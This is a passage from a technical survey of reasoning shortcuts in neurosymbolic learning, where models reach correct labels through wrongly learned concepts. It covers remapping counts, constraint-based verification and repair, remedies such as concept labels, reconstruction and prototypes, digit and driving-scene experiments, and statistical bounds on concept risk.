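The $k$-unambiguity condition rules out deterministic shortcuts if the training data contain every repeated input $(c, \dots, c)$. A shared extractor turns this input into another repeated input, $(\bar\alpha(c), \dots, \bar\alpha(c))$. The two must have the same label, which $k$-unambiguity allows only if $\bar\alpha(c) = c$. For digit sums, this is the same as the argument that uses a loop at every point of the graph.

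But $k$-unambiguity is a property of the rule alone, so it does not guarantee that repeated inputs occur. The training set with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 uses a 2-unambiguous rule and still allows 60 maps, most of which misread at least two digits. This example shows that $k$-unambiguity bounds the concept error by the label error only under a further assumption, although the 2026 overview presents the bound as holding for any distribution of the training data. It is enough to assume that the objects in each input come independently from the same source. A digit that makes up a share $q$ of the images then appears twice in a share $q^2$ of the pairs, so every digit that occurs has a loop. Under that assumption, the concept error falls to zero as the label error does, though how many examples this takes is a separate question.

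A rule can fail the condition and still identify the concepts on a particular dataset. Suppose the label is the first digit minus the second. Any digit paired with itself gives the label 0, so the rule is as ambiguous as possible under the condition. Yet if all 100 pairs occur in training, the only remappings that preserve the labels shift every digit by the same amount, and any nonzero shift would move some digit outside the range 0 to 9. The condition is stricter because Wang and colleagues require a model to be learnable under any data distribution. If the data contain only the digit 7, for example, every label is 0, and an extractor that reads each 7 as a 3 makes no label errors but gets every concept wrong.

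Bortolotti and colleagues' earlier experiment with odd and even sums shows a more typical failure. All ten repeated pairs have an even sum, so the rule is ambiguous. With all 100 pairs in the training set, a shared extractor keeps the labels correct if it maps even digits to even digits and odd digits to odd digits, or if it swaps the two groups. In either case, each digit can go to five digits, which gives $2 \cdot 5^{10} = 19{,}531{,}250$ maps.

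### Shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem

The graph argument works for sums, but a designer may have different rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a *constraint satisfaction problem*, which means finding values for variables that meet a list of conditions. In the paper's arithmetic examples, each kind of image, such as images of a 4, has one variable, whose value is the digit the network reads in those images. Each training sum adds a condition. Every solution other than the intended one is a shortcut, so the task has no shortcuts if the conditions have exactly one solution.

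Most of their theory considers only one-to-one solutions, in which the network never gives two kinds of image the same value. This excludes every shortcut in their task MNIST-Half, which uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The loop at 0 determines 0 and 1, but the path 3–2–4 is bipartite and allows two shifts. One maps 2 to 3, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3, and the other maps 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 2. Both give two different digits the same value, so the search restricted to one-to-one solutions finds neither.

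An ordinary network can merge two digits, and the only shortcut in the 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3 task does so by reading both 0 and 2 as 1. Takemura and colleagues argue that restricting the search to one-to-one solutions loses nothing when the intended solution is the only one. But a designer cannot tell from the restricted search whether other solutions exist. The unrestricted search, which their software also supports, is the safer check.

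#### The swap test

Takemura and colleagues looked for a simple test of whether the solution is unique. They call a set of conditions *discriminative* if swapping two values in a valid solution never produces another valid solution. A task without one-to-one shortcuts must have discriminative conditions, since a successful swap would itself be a shortcut. In the driving task, the variables can be the network's two outputs, and their values can be the names "red light" and "pedestrian". Swapping the names leaves the rule "stop if either is present" unchanged, so the test detects this shortcut. In MNIST-Half, swapping 2 and 3 preserves 2 + 3 = 5 but violates 2 + 4 = 6, because 3 + 4 is 7, so this pair passes the test.

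Passing the test for every pair does not guarantee a unique solution. For example, suppose three variables take values from 0, 1 and 2, and the conditions require the second to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, where 0 follows 2. The intended solution is (0,1,2), but (1,2,0) and (2,0,1) also fit. No swap can turn one solution into another, because a swap changes only two positions and these solutions differ in all three.

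The conditions in the counterexample link all three variables, so the shortcuts do not come from separate components. An odd cycle would not remove them either. If we closed the triangle by also requiring the first variable to follow the third, all three solutions would still fit. The argument from odd cycles depends on the form of the rule, because the error changes sign from one variable to the next for sums but stays the same for "one more than". Takemura and colleagues leave open which properties of the conditions guarantee a unique solution in general.

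#### The cost of checking and repairing a task

Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is *coNP-complete* when the rules can be arbitrary. A single shortcut quickly proves that the answer is no, but no known algorithm can efficiently confirm a yes for every task. The proof translates an arbitrary logical formula into conditions whose shortcuts correspond to the ways of making the formula true, so counting the shortcuts is as hard as counting the formula's solutions, which is *#P-complete*. For sums of two digits, however, a computer can find the components and odd cycles of the graph almost instantly.

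Their verification algorithm uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver lists all the solutions of a set of rules. The algorithm first checks that the intended solution meets the conditions, then excludes it and searches for another. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts.

If a repair algorithm finds a shortcut, it picks a variable on which the shortcut and the intended solution differ, adds the correct value of that variable as a new condition, and searches again. Every round removes at least one shortcut and keeps the intended solution. In practice, each new condition is concept supervision, because someone has to label what that kind of image shows. The algorithm does not look for the smallest set of conditions. Finding that set is NP-hard when each candidate condition can determine several variables, meaning no efficient method is known for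 all cases.

With the digits 0 to 3 and the training sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, eight one-to-one solutions fit the data. Telling the model which images show a 0 leaves two solutions, because the first sum then determines the reading of 3, while 1 and 2 can still be swapped. A second answer, telling it which images show a 1, leaves only the intended solution. One answer could not have been enough, because it has four possible values and there are eight solutions to separate.

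Takemura and colleagues ran both algorithms on eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark collection by Bortolotti and colleagues, and capped each search at 10,000 solutions. Every search took less than a second. The table gives the number of shortcuts for five of the tasks and the number of conditions the repair algorithm added in the search without the one-to-one restriction.

| Task | Variables | Shortcuts, unrestricted | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Conditions added |
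|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |

The graph formula reproduces the unrestricted counts for MNIST-Half and for MNIST-EvenOdd, another set of digit sums. For the tasks without digits, Takemura and colleagues used between two and eight artificial examples instead of the training data. The full training data would add conditions, which could only lower the counts. A count of zero would therefore also hold for the full task, but a large count may be higher than the number of shortcuts that remain with the full training data.

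On two other tasks, CLE4EVR with 8 variables and SDD-OIA with 21, the repair algorithm had not succeeded after 100 rounds. Takemura and colleagues link the failure on SDD-OIA to the hardness of finding a minimal repair, but the algorithm does not try to find one, so this cannot be the reason. As they describe it, each round determines a new variable, so the algorithm should finish within 8 rounds on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA. The cause is more likely the implementation or how they encoded these tasks.

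The successful repairs also differ greatly in how many conditions they add. The digit tasks needed only one or two because their sums relate the digits to one another, so one correct reading determines several others. Kandinsky and BDD-OIA needed as many conditions as they have variables. With so few examples, their repair amounted to giving the model the meaning of every output.

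## How further tasks, concept labels and reconstruction limit the remappings

Restricting the extractor works well when the input divides into separate objects, such as two digits. A dashcam image does not divide so easily, and a network that sees the whole image can still learn any of the driving task's 27 label-preserving maps. Other remedies leave the network as it is and give the maps more conditions to meet. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues analysed three of these remedies: further tasks, concept labels and reconstruction of the input. With any of them, the count becomes

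$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \,\in\, \mathrm{supp}(G)} (\beta \circ \alpha)(g) = \beta(g) \;\wedge\; \text{added condition on } \alpha \Big\}$$

The identity remapping, which is the intended solution, meets all three added conditions as long as the extra labels are correct. The conditions can therefore rule out shortcuts without ruling out the intended solution.

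### Several tasks on the same concepts

*Multi-task learning* trains one extractor on $T$ tasks that use the same concepts but different rules. If $\beta^{(t)}$ is the inference layer of task $t$, the condition is

$$\bigwedge_{g \,\in\, \mathrm{supp}(G)} \; \bigwedge_{t=1}^{T} \; (\beta^{(t)} \circ \alpha)(g) = \beta^{(t)}(g)$$

This result, Proposition 4 in the paper, assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label in every task, and that all tasks have the same distribution of concepts. Training on several tasks is then equivalent to training on one task whose label lists all the individual labels.

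Suppose the engineers also record what the ambulance should do in each of the four driving scenes. The ambulance stops only for pedestrians, so the labels for the car and the ambulance are "go, go" for (0,0), "stop, go" for (1,0), and "stop, stop" for both (0,1) and (1,1). Grouping the vectors by their labels gives classes of size one, one and two, which leaves $1^1 \cdot 1^1 \cdot 2^2 = 4$ maps. All four recognise pedestrians correctly, but three misreport the red light in at least one scene with a pedestrian.

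Recording the ambulance's action rules out more maps in some scenes than in others. If the engineers record it only for a lone pedestrian, 18 maps remain, but if they record it only for a lone red light, 9 remain, because (1,0) is the only vector for which the car stops and the ambulance goes.

A designer can also add constraints to the existing rules. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the concept "green light" and a rule that red and green lights never appear together. A model that always swaps "red light" and "pedestrian" would then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appeared at a green light. An unrestricted extractor could still satisfy the rule by swapping the two concepts only in scenes without a green light. For the six scenes possible under the new rule, the constraint reduces the number of label-preserving ways to read them from $6^4 \cdot 2^2 = 5{,}184$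 to $4^4 \cdot 2^2 = 1{,}024$. The rule for digit sums can't be edited this way, because any change would make it something other than addition.

### Labels for some of the concepts

The ambulance's action depends only on whether there is a pedestrian, so recording it amounts to labelling that concept. *Concept supervision* does this directly. Annotators mark the values of some concepts, and training adds a term $\log p(C_i = g_i \mid x)$ for each value they mark. If $I$ is the set of labelled concepts and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of concept vectors whose images have these labels, the condition (Proposition 5) is

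$$\bigwedge_{g \,\in\, \mathcal{S}} \; \bigwedge_{i \,\in\, I} \; \alpha_i(g) = g_i$$

It assumes only that the input determines the concepts, because the rules play no part in it.

If annotators label "red light" in all four scenes, a lone pedestrian must map to a "stop" vector without a red light, which can only be (0,1). The vectors (1,0) and (1,1) can each map to itself or to the other, so 4 maps remain. Adding the ambulance task also determines "pedestrian" in every scene, which leaves only the identity.

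Annotators could instead label every concept, but only in some scenes. If $\nu_y$ is the number of fully labelled vectors with label $y$ and the extractor is unrestricted, the count with complete data is

$$N = \prod_y |C_y|^{\,|C_y| - \nu_y}$$

Fully labelling one "stop" scene leaves 9 maps, labelling two leaves 3, and labelling all three leaves only the identity. In March 2023, Marconato and colleagues pointed out that the number of scenes to label grows in proportion to the number of concept combinations, and so exponentially with the number of concepts. Large pretrained models could supply the labels more cheaply, but the 2026 overview warns that they can get even basic concepts wrong, and requiring maps to match those wrong labels would exclude the identity.

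### Reconstructing the input

A *reconstruction penalty* needs no annotations. A second network, the decoder, tries to reproduce the input $x$ from the learned concepts $c$ and a separate code $z$ for the style. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,z) \sim p(c,z \mid x)}\big[\log p_{\text{dec}}(x \mid c, z)\big]$$

If the extractor outputs (1,0) both for pedestrians and for red lights, the decoder cannot know which to draw. It would need to give each a probability of 1, which is impossible. The penalty is therefore lowest only if different concept vectors stay different (Proposition 6):

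$$\bigwedge_{g \neq g' \,\in\, \mathrm{supp}(G)} \alpha(g) \neq \alpha(g')$$

With complete data and an unrestricted extractor, this leaves the $\prod_y |C_y|!$ invertible maps. For the driving task, $3! \cdot 1! = 6$ of the 27 maps remain, including the one that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian". Under this swap, the decoder learns to draw a pedestrian whenever the concept "red light" is present.

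Proposition 6 assumes that the input determines the concepts and that the model keeps concepts and style separate. Without this separation, the extractor could output (1,0) for every "stop" scene and record in $z$ which of the three scenes the image shows. The reconstruction would be perfect, and all 27 maps would remain.

Reconstruction also removes mixtures. Further tasks and concept labels do this only when they leave a single possible vector for each scene. Under reconstruction, two scenes cannot share a learned vector even with small probability, because the decoder would then sometimes reconstruct the wrong scene. With complete data, there are exactly as many scenes as vectors, so each scene can map to only one vector, and the six-dimensional set of optima shrinks to six separate points.

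If annotators also fully label some scenes, the count is $\prod_y (|C_y| - \nu_y)!$. With reconstruction, one vector in each class needs no label, because the last scene can only map to the last unused vector. The table gives the number of maps left in the driving task when all four scenes occur in training.

| Added information | Maps left | Maps left with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 6 |
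| Both concepts labelled in one "stop" scene | 9 | 2 |
| Both concepts labelled in two "stop" scenes | 3 | 1 |
| "Red light" labelled in every scene | 4 | 2 |
| Ambulance task in every scene | 4 | 2 |
| "Red light" labels and ambulance task | 1 | 1 |

With "red light" labels and reconstruction, only one shortcut remains. It swaps (1,0) and (1,1), so at a red light the model predicts a pedestrian exactly when there is none.

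For three-bit XOR, reconstruction reduces the number of remappings from 65,536 to 576. In the March 2023 experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on this task with a decoder. The model predicted the labels and reconstructed the bits, but it had learned a shortcut.

### Sums, products and the order of two digits

Suppose a model must predict both the sum and the product of two digits, and all 100 pairs occur in training. The sum $s$ and the product $p$ determine the two digits, which are the solutions of $t^2 - st + p = 0$, but they do not determine which digit is on the left. The 45 pairs of different digits therefore form classes of two vectors, such as (4,5) and (5,4), and the ten repeated pairs have classes of their own. With an unrestricted extractor, the count is

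$$N = (2^2)^{45} = 2^{90} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{27}$$

This is far below the $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ maps for sums alone, but the order of the digits remains unknown. Reconstruction reduces the count to $2^{45}$, because each of the 45 pairs can still be kept or swapped. It cannot remove the swaps, since the decoder can learn to draw the digits in the opposite order. A third task, predicting whether the left digit is larger, would remove them. Predicting only the sum and the difference (left minus right) would also leave only the identity.

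If all 100 digit pairs occur in training, a shared extractor needs only the sums to identify the digits, but with few pairs it may need further tasks. In the earlier training set, with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the sums allow 60 readings of the four digits. Adding a task that asks whether the left digit is larger reduces these to 15. Adding the product instead leaves four, because swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same is true of 3 and 2. Marconato and colleagues incorrectly state in the overview that the sum and product leave only the correct reading. That requires the sum, the product and the comparison together.

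### Remedies that add no condition to the count

Some remedies change what training rewards without reliably excluding any set of maps. One is to add an entropy term, which penalises a model for using some concept values much more often than others. The 2023 version is

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H\big(p(C_i)\big)$$

Here $p(C_i)$ is the average prediction for concept $i$ over the data, and $H$ is its entropy, scaled so that its maximum is 1.

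This term can discourage a network from giving the same answer for every image. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a related failure with rules of the form "if P, then Q". A model can satisfy such a rule without learning Q by always predicting that P is false. If the only driving rule were "if there is a red light, stop", a model could satisfy it by never predicting a red light.

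But the true concepts need not have high entropy. Suppose 10% of the images contain a red light and 30% contain a pedestrian, independently of each other. The correct extractor has entropies of 0.47 and 0.88, so its penalty is about 0.32. The car stops in 37% of the scenes. An extractor that reports both a red light and a pedestrian in every "stop" scene has an entropy of 0.95 for each concept, so the entropy term would penalise this shortcut by only 0.05, less than the correct concepts.

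The 2026 overview suggests measuring the entropy of complete concept vectors, which would penalise that shortcut. However, because the true scenes are not equally common, this measure would favour an extractor that spreads its probability evenly over the three "stop" vectors in every "stop" scene.

*Concept smoothing* prevents the extractor from being too certain of any concept vector. This excludes every deterministic shortcut, but also the identity. A mixture can remain. For example, if an extractor assigns probability one half to each of (1,0) and (0,1) when it sees only a pedestrian or only a red light, the model still predicts "stop" with certainty. But on an empty road, any uncertainty about the concepts lowers the probability of the correct label. Smoothing can therefore prevent a model from reaching maximum likelihood, although the overview reports that it lowers a bound on the concept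 error.

*Contrastive learning* trains the extractor to give the same concepts for two versions of an image, such as a digit and a slightly rotated copy, and different concepts for different images. This discourages merging concepts, much as reconstruction does, and it is easier to train because it needs no decoder. But different images can have the same concepts. The driving task has only four concept vectors, so any five images include two with the same vector, and the objective would push the concepts extracted from those two apart. The overview gives no guarantee that contrastive learning reduces the count and lists no test of it as a remedy for reasoning shortcuts.

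### Tests on digits

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested several of these remedies with shared extractors, averaging each result over ten runs. In MNIST-AddMul, the models had to predict the sum, the product or both for the three digit pairs from the earlier sum experiment (0 and 1, 0 and 2, 1 and 3).

The sums allow two readings of the four digits. The products allow 20, because 0 must be read correctly, but 1 and 3 can be exchanged and 2 can be read as any digit, since 2 is only multiplied by 0. The paper's count is 8 because it includes only four values for the 2. Only the correct reading fits both the sums and the products. The table gives the F1 scores for labels and concepts, in that order.

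| Task | Readings | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Product | 20 | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Both | 1 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

These results match the theory closely. On the product task, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never classified the 2 correctly, and the confusion matrix shown for DeepProbLog has only the 0 correct. Training on both tasks raised the concept scores to at least 98.3. The product task allows more concept mappings than the sum task but gave better concept scores. This is because some of its shortcuts get only the 2 wrong, while the sum task's one shortcut gets all four digits wrong.

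MNIST-EvenOdd was harder. Its training set contains 16 of the 100 digit pairs, 8 with only even digits and 8 with only odd digits. The sums are:

- 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 for the even digits
- 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9 for the odd digits

The graph argument leaves six readings of each group, so there are $6 \cdot 6 = 36$ combined readings, and 35 of them are shortcuts. The 2023 paper gives $7 \cdot 7 = 49$, but its equations allow only 36. Every incorrect reading of a group gets all five of its digits wrong.

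In theory, concept labels for two digits are enough, because reading a 4 correctly determines all the even digits and reading a 9 correctly determines all the odd ones. Marconato and colleagues therefore provided concept labels only for 4 and 9. The table again gives the label score followed by the concept score.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
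| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

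No remedy worked on its own for any of the three methods, even though concept labels alone exclude all 35 shortcuts in theory. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks learned nearly all the digits only when training combined concept labels with the entropy term. For the Semantic Loss, no combination raised the concept score above 61.5.

### Why training can miss the only optimum

The theory describes the best value of the training objective, but training changes the network in small steps and can stop at a worse solution. On MNIST-EvenOdd without any remedy, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks learned shortcuts that used only three digits. One shortcut maps 0 and 6 to 3, 2 and 8 to 5, and 4 to 7, which keeps all the even sums correct because 3 + 3 = 6, 5 + 5 = 10, 7 + 3 = 10 and 7 + 5 = 12.

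Suppose a network has learned this shortcut and now receives labels for images of a 4. Correcting only the 4 would make two sums wrong, since the network would read 4 + 6 as 4 + 3 = 7 and 4 + 8 as 4 + 5 = 9. To keep the sums correct, it must change its readings of all five digits together.

A simplified calculation shows how this can stop training. Suppose the network reads a 4 correctly with probability $q$ and as 7 with probability $1-q$, and is certain of its shortcut readings for the other digits. Let each of the four sums have weight 1 in the objective and the concept label have weight $w$. The part of the objective that depends on $q$ is

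$$w \log q + 2 \log(1-q)$$

It is highest at $q = w/(w+2)$. With $w = 1$, this gives $q = 1/3$, so a 4 is still most likely to be read as a 7.

Now let the network read a 6 correctly with a small probability $r$ and as 3 otherwise. This affects the sums 4 + 6 and 0 + 6, whose log-probabilities add up to

$$\log\big(qr + (1-q)(1-r)\big) + \log(1-r)$$

At $r = 0$, the slope of this expression is $(3q-2)/(1-q)$, which is negative when $q$ is below 2/3. Training then pushes the reading of 6 back to 3. The same happens for 8. Nothing pushes the readings of 0 and 2 to change as long as those of 6 and 8 stay the same. The concept label can start a correction only if $q$ exceeds 2/3, which requires $w > 4$. With a smaller weight, the network stays at the shortcut, even though the correct readings would improve the terms for the concept label and for both sums with a 4, and keep the other two sums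 correct.

This could explain why DeepProbLog still misread the 4 and the 9 after training with labels for them. For Logic Tensor Networks, Marconato and colleagues found that concept labels interfered with the main objective, and they gave them a weight of only 0.01. They also chose the training settings first by the score on the task labels in the validation data, which cannot distinguish a shortcut from the correct solution.

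The model trained with the Semantic Loss failed differently. It learned to classify the 4 and the 9 correctly but kept a shortcut for other digits. A separate neural layer predicts the sum and need not follow the rules, so the sum can be correct even when the predicted digits do not add up to it.

The entropy term probably helped the other two methods because it penalises solutions that use only three digits. Of the 36 readings, only the correct one and one that swaps the even and odd digits give each digit a different value. Concept labels then rule out the swapped reading.

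Combining remedies does not always help. Smoothing keeps the extractor uncertain, while concept labels and reconstruction push it toward certainty, so no model can fully meet both aims. Each extra loss term also adds a weight that the designer must choose.

### Prototypes

A more recent method changes how concept labels influence the rest of the data. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a network that turns each image into a point in space, called an embedding. The average embedding of a few labelled examples of a concept value, such as "pedestrian present", is the *prototype* of that value. For a new image with embedding $z$, the probability of value $v$ depends on the distance to its prototype $\mu_v$:

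$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\|z - \mu_v\|^2)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(-\|z - \mu_{v'}\|^2)}$$

When the rules push an image towards a different concept value, the size of the gradient depends on how close the image already is to each prototype. In one example with an image of a dog, the gradients for "dog", "cat", "duck" and "shark" are about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005 in size. In an ordinary network with the Semantic Loss, all four would be about 1.0. Prototypes therefore make it harder for the rules to make the network classify a dog as a shark.

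Unlike an entropy term, prototypes add a condition to the count of remappings, which is that every concept value with a labelled example must keep its meaning. If every value has an example, only the identity remains. This result depends on the strong assumption that the embeddings of all images with the same concepts lie closest to the same prototype. One labelled pedestrian then determines how the model classifies every other pedestrian. If the embeddings of pedestrians at night formed a separate group near the prototype for "no pedestrian", the labelled example would not correct their classification.

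With one labelled example per concept, Andolfi and Giunchiglia raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 score from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task with images of coloured shapes. These are the strongest results so far for a remedy that needs so few labels, but digits and simple shapes are the kind of images most likely to form separate groups.

### Tests on driving scenes

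The results were less clear-cut on real driving images. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues also tried remedies on the full BDD-OIA task, where DeepProbLog alone had F1 scores of 71.4 for labels and 39.4 for concepts. Adding the entropy term raised these to 72.1 and 48.1. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the label score to 68.2. Using both gave 68.3 for labels and 61.7 for concepts.

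Shortcuts do not cause all the errors that remain at a concept score of about 60. An extractor trained only on concept labels, without any influence from the actions, scored 60.3, so much of the remaining error must come from the difficulty of recognising the concepts or from the annotations themselves. For example, every version of the model learned to predict that the left-turn concepts were absent, which is how the faulty annotations often marked them.

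Reconstruction is also difficult here, because a decoder would have to redraw an entire street scene to show that the extractor had recognised one pedestrian. The 2026 overview suggests that this would require extra information, such as the outlines of objects. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report that prototypes improve the concepts on BDD-OIA too. However, the overview lists BDD-OIA results for only four remedies (prototypes, concept labels, entropy terms and Abductive Learning), and according to it none of them prevents all shortcuts there.

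## What a finite training set guarantees about the concepts

The counts of remappings apply to models that predict every label correctly on unlimited data, but training sets are finite and models make mistakes. An engineer whose model gets 1% of the labels wrong would want to know how many concepts it can get wrong, and how many more examples it would take to reduce that number. Statistical learning theory addresses such questions by bounding a model's *risk*, its average loss on new inputs from the training distribution.

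### Label risk, concept risk and shortcut risk

To measure how far the concepts lag behind the labels, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, compare two losses. The *label risk* is the loss that training tries to minimise, and the *concept risk* is the loss that it would minimise if annotators had marked every concept:

$$\mathcal{R}_Y(f) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(y \mid x; K)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathcal{R}_C(f) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(g \mid x)\big]$$

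The *shortcut risk* is the difference, $\mathcal{R}_C - \mathcal{R}_Y$. (Yang and colleagues subtract the label loss on the training set, whereas the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues uses the expected loss, as here.)

With a probabilistic inference layer, the probability of the correct label includes the probability of the true concept vector. The shortcut risk is therefore never negative, and it equals

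$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_f(g \mid x)}{p_f(y \mid x; K)}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(g \mid x, y)\big]$$

This is the loss on the concepts that remains once the label is known. The extractor in the earlier example gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, so "stop" has probability 0.92 and a loss of 0.08. If the image shows only a red light, the true concept vector has probability 0.72 and the concept loss is 0.33. If it shows only a pedestrian, the true vector has probability 0.02 and the concept loss is 3.91, but the label loss is still 0.08.

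*A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, 2025) points out that a low shortcut risk does not imply accurate concepts. Suppose an image shows a lone pedestrian, and an extractor assigns a probability of 0.01 to that scene and 0.99 to an empty road. The concept loss and the label loss are both 4.61, so their difference is zero, although the extractor is almost certain of the wrong scene. The shortcut risk is informative about the concepts only when the label risk is low.

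### Knowledge complexity

How large the gap can become depends on how far each label narrows down the concepts. Yang and colleagues measure this by the *knowledge complexity*, the average number of concept vectors that the label rules out:

$$\mathrm{KC} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \not\models K\}\Big] = |\mathcal{C}| - \mathbb{E}_y\big[|C_y|\big]$$

Suppose the four driving scenes are equally likely. "Stop" has probability 3/4 and rules out one vector, the empty road. "Go" has probability 1/4 and rules out the other three. The knowledge complexity is therefore

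$$\tfrac{3}{4} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 3 = 1.5$$

The maximum is $|\mathcal{C}| - 1 = 3$, because a correct label can never rule out the true vector. The value depends on the data as well as the rules. With the earlier rates of 10% for red lights and 30% for pedestrians, 63% of the scenes are empty roads, and the value rises to 2.26. It reaches 3 only if every scene is an empty road.

### Perfect labels with unbounded concept risk

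Yang and colleagues prove that if the knowledge complexity is below $|\mathcal{C}| - 1$ and the extractor is unrestricted, then some extractors have zero label risk and arbitrarily large concept risk.

For the proof, note that an average below the maximum means that at least one label in the data rules out fewer than $|\mathcal{C}| - 1$ vectors. Its label class $C_y$ then contains at least two. Choose a vector $g$ from this class that occurs with positive probability, and another vector $c$ from the same class. Let the extractor give $g$ a probability of $t$ and $c$ a probability of $1-t$ on every image of $g$, and let it be correct on all other images. Both vectors lead to the same label, so the label risk is zero. The concept risk is

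$$\mathcal{R}_C = -\,p^*(g) \log t$$

which grows without limit as $t$ approaches zero.

The original proof uses an extractor that is wrong on every input. No such extractor exists for the driving task, because only one concept vector leads to "go". However, an extractor that is wrong about a single scene is enough for the argument.

The concept risk can be unbounded partly because the loss is logarithmic, which penalises confident mistakes without limit, even if they are rare. In the driving task, an extractor with perfect labels recognises the empty road, so it misreads at most 3/4 of scenes. Its concept risk is still infinite if it confidently swaps pedestrians and red lights, but only $\tfrac{3}{4}\log 3 \approx 0.82$ if it divides its probability equally among the three "stop" vectors.

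The theorem shows that a bad solution exists but does not show that training finds it. The correct extractor also has zero label risk, and the proof does not consider the path that training takes. The knowledge complexity would be the same if every training run found the correct extractor.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the average number of digit pairs consistent with a label indicates at most a tendency to misread the digits. They built six versions of the digit-sum task, in which this average rose from 7.4 to 8.8. One form of Abductive Learning read 80.6% of the digits correctly on the version with the lowest average and 19.5% on the one with the highest, though its results varied widely between runs. DeepProbLog did best on the third version, with 53.2%, and reached only 22.9% on the first. Another form of Abductive Learning used a pretrained network to choose among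 the consistent pairs and read at least 98.5% of the digits correctly on all six versions, although the pretrained network alone classified only 38.2% correctly.

### Bounds for smoothed and pretrained extractors

The proof needs an extractor that can be confidently wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore consider two assumptions that prevent this, and under each they bound the expected shortcut risk by

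$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(|\mathcal{C}| - \mathrm{KC}\big) + \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the assumption. Under smoothing, the largest probability that the extractor gives any vector is at most $\eta$ times the smallest, and $\gamma = \log \eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\mathcal{C}|$. With $\eta = 10$, the bound for the driving task is 3.45. But the extractor can then give no scene a probability above 10/13, so it can't recognise even an empty road with certainty.

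If pretraining ensures that the extractor gives each wrong concept vector a probability of at most 0.05, the published bound for the driving task is 0.46. A direct argument gives a tighter bound. The true vector must have a probability of at least 0.85, so the concept risk is at most 0.16, and the shortcut risk can't exceed the concept risk. The published bound also stays above 0.45 however good the pretraining is, because its first term doesn't depend on the extractor.

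A finite training set adds two terms to the bound, one that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples and another that grows with the flexibility of the network. More examples reduce the uncertainty about the label risk, but they don't change the first term, which was already in the bound.

Yang and colleagues also prove that Abductive Learning has a lower shortcut risk than methods such as DeepProbLog. Shortcut risk is the concept risk minus the training loss. The proof compares the methods on the same extractor, so their concept risk is identical, and Abductive Learning has the lower shortcut risk only because its training loss is larger. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect better concepts from Abductive Learning.

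### How many examples a shared extractor needs

Even the sum of two digits falls below the maximum knowledge complexity. When all 100 pairs are equally likely, an average of 6.7 pairs are consistent with a given sum, so an unrestricted extractor can have unbounded concept risk. Applying one shared extractor to each digit separately allows a much stronger guarantee.

Wang and colleagues, in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, count mistakes instead of using logarithms. The concept error $R_C$ is the share of objects that the extractor misreads, and the label error $R_Y$ is the share of inputs for which the rules then give the wrong label. If the rule is $k$-unambiguous, meaning that inputs which repeat different values always have different labels, then for small label errors

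$$R_C \le \mathcal{O}\big(R_Y^{1/k}\big)$$

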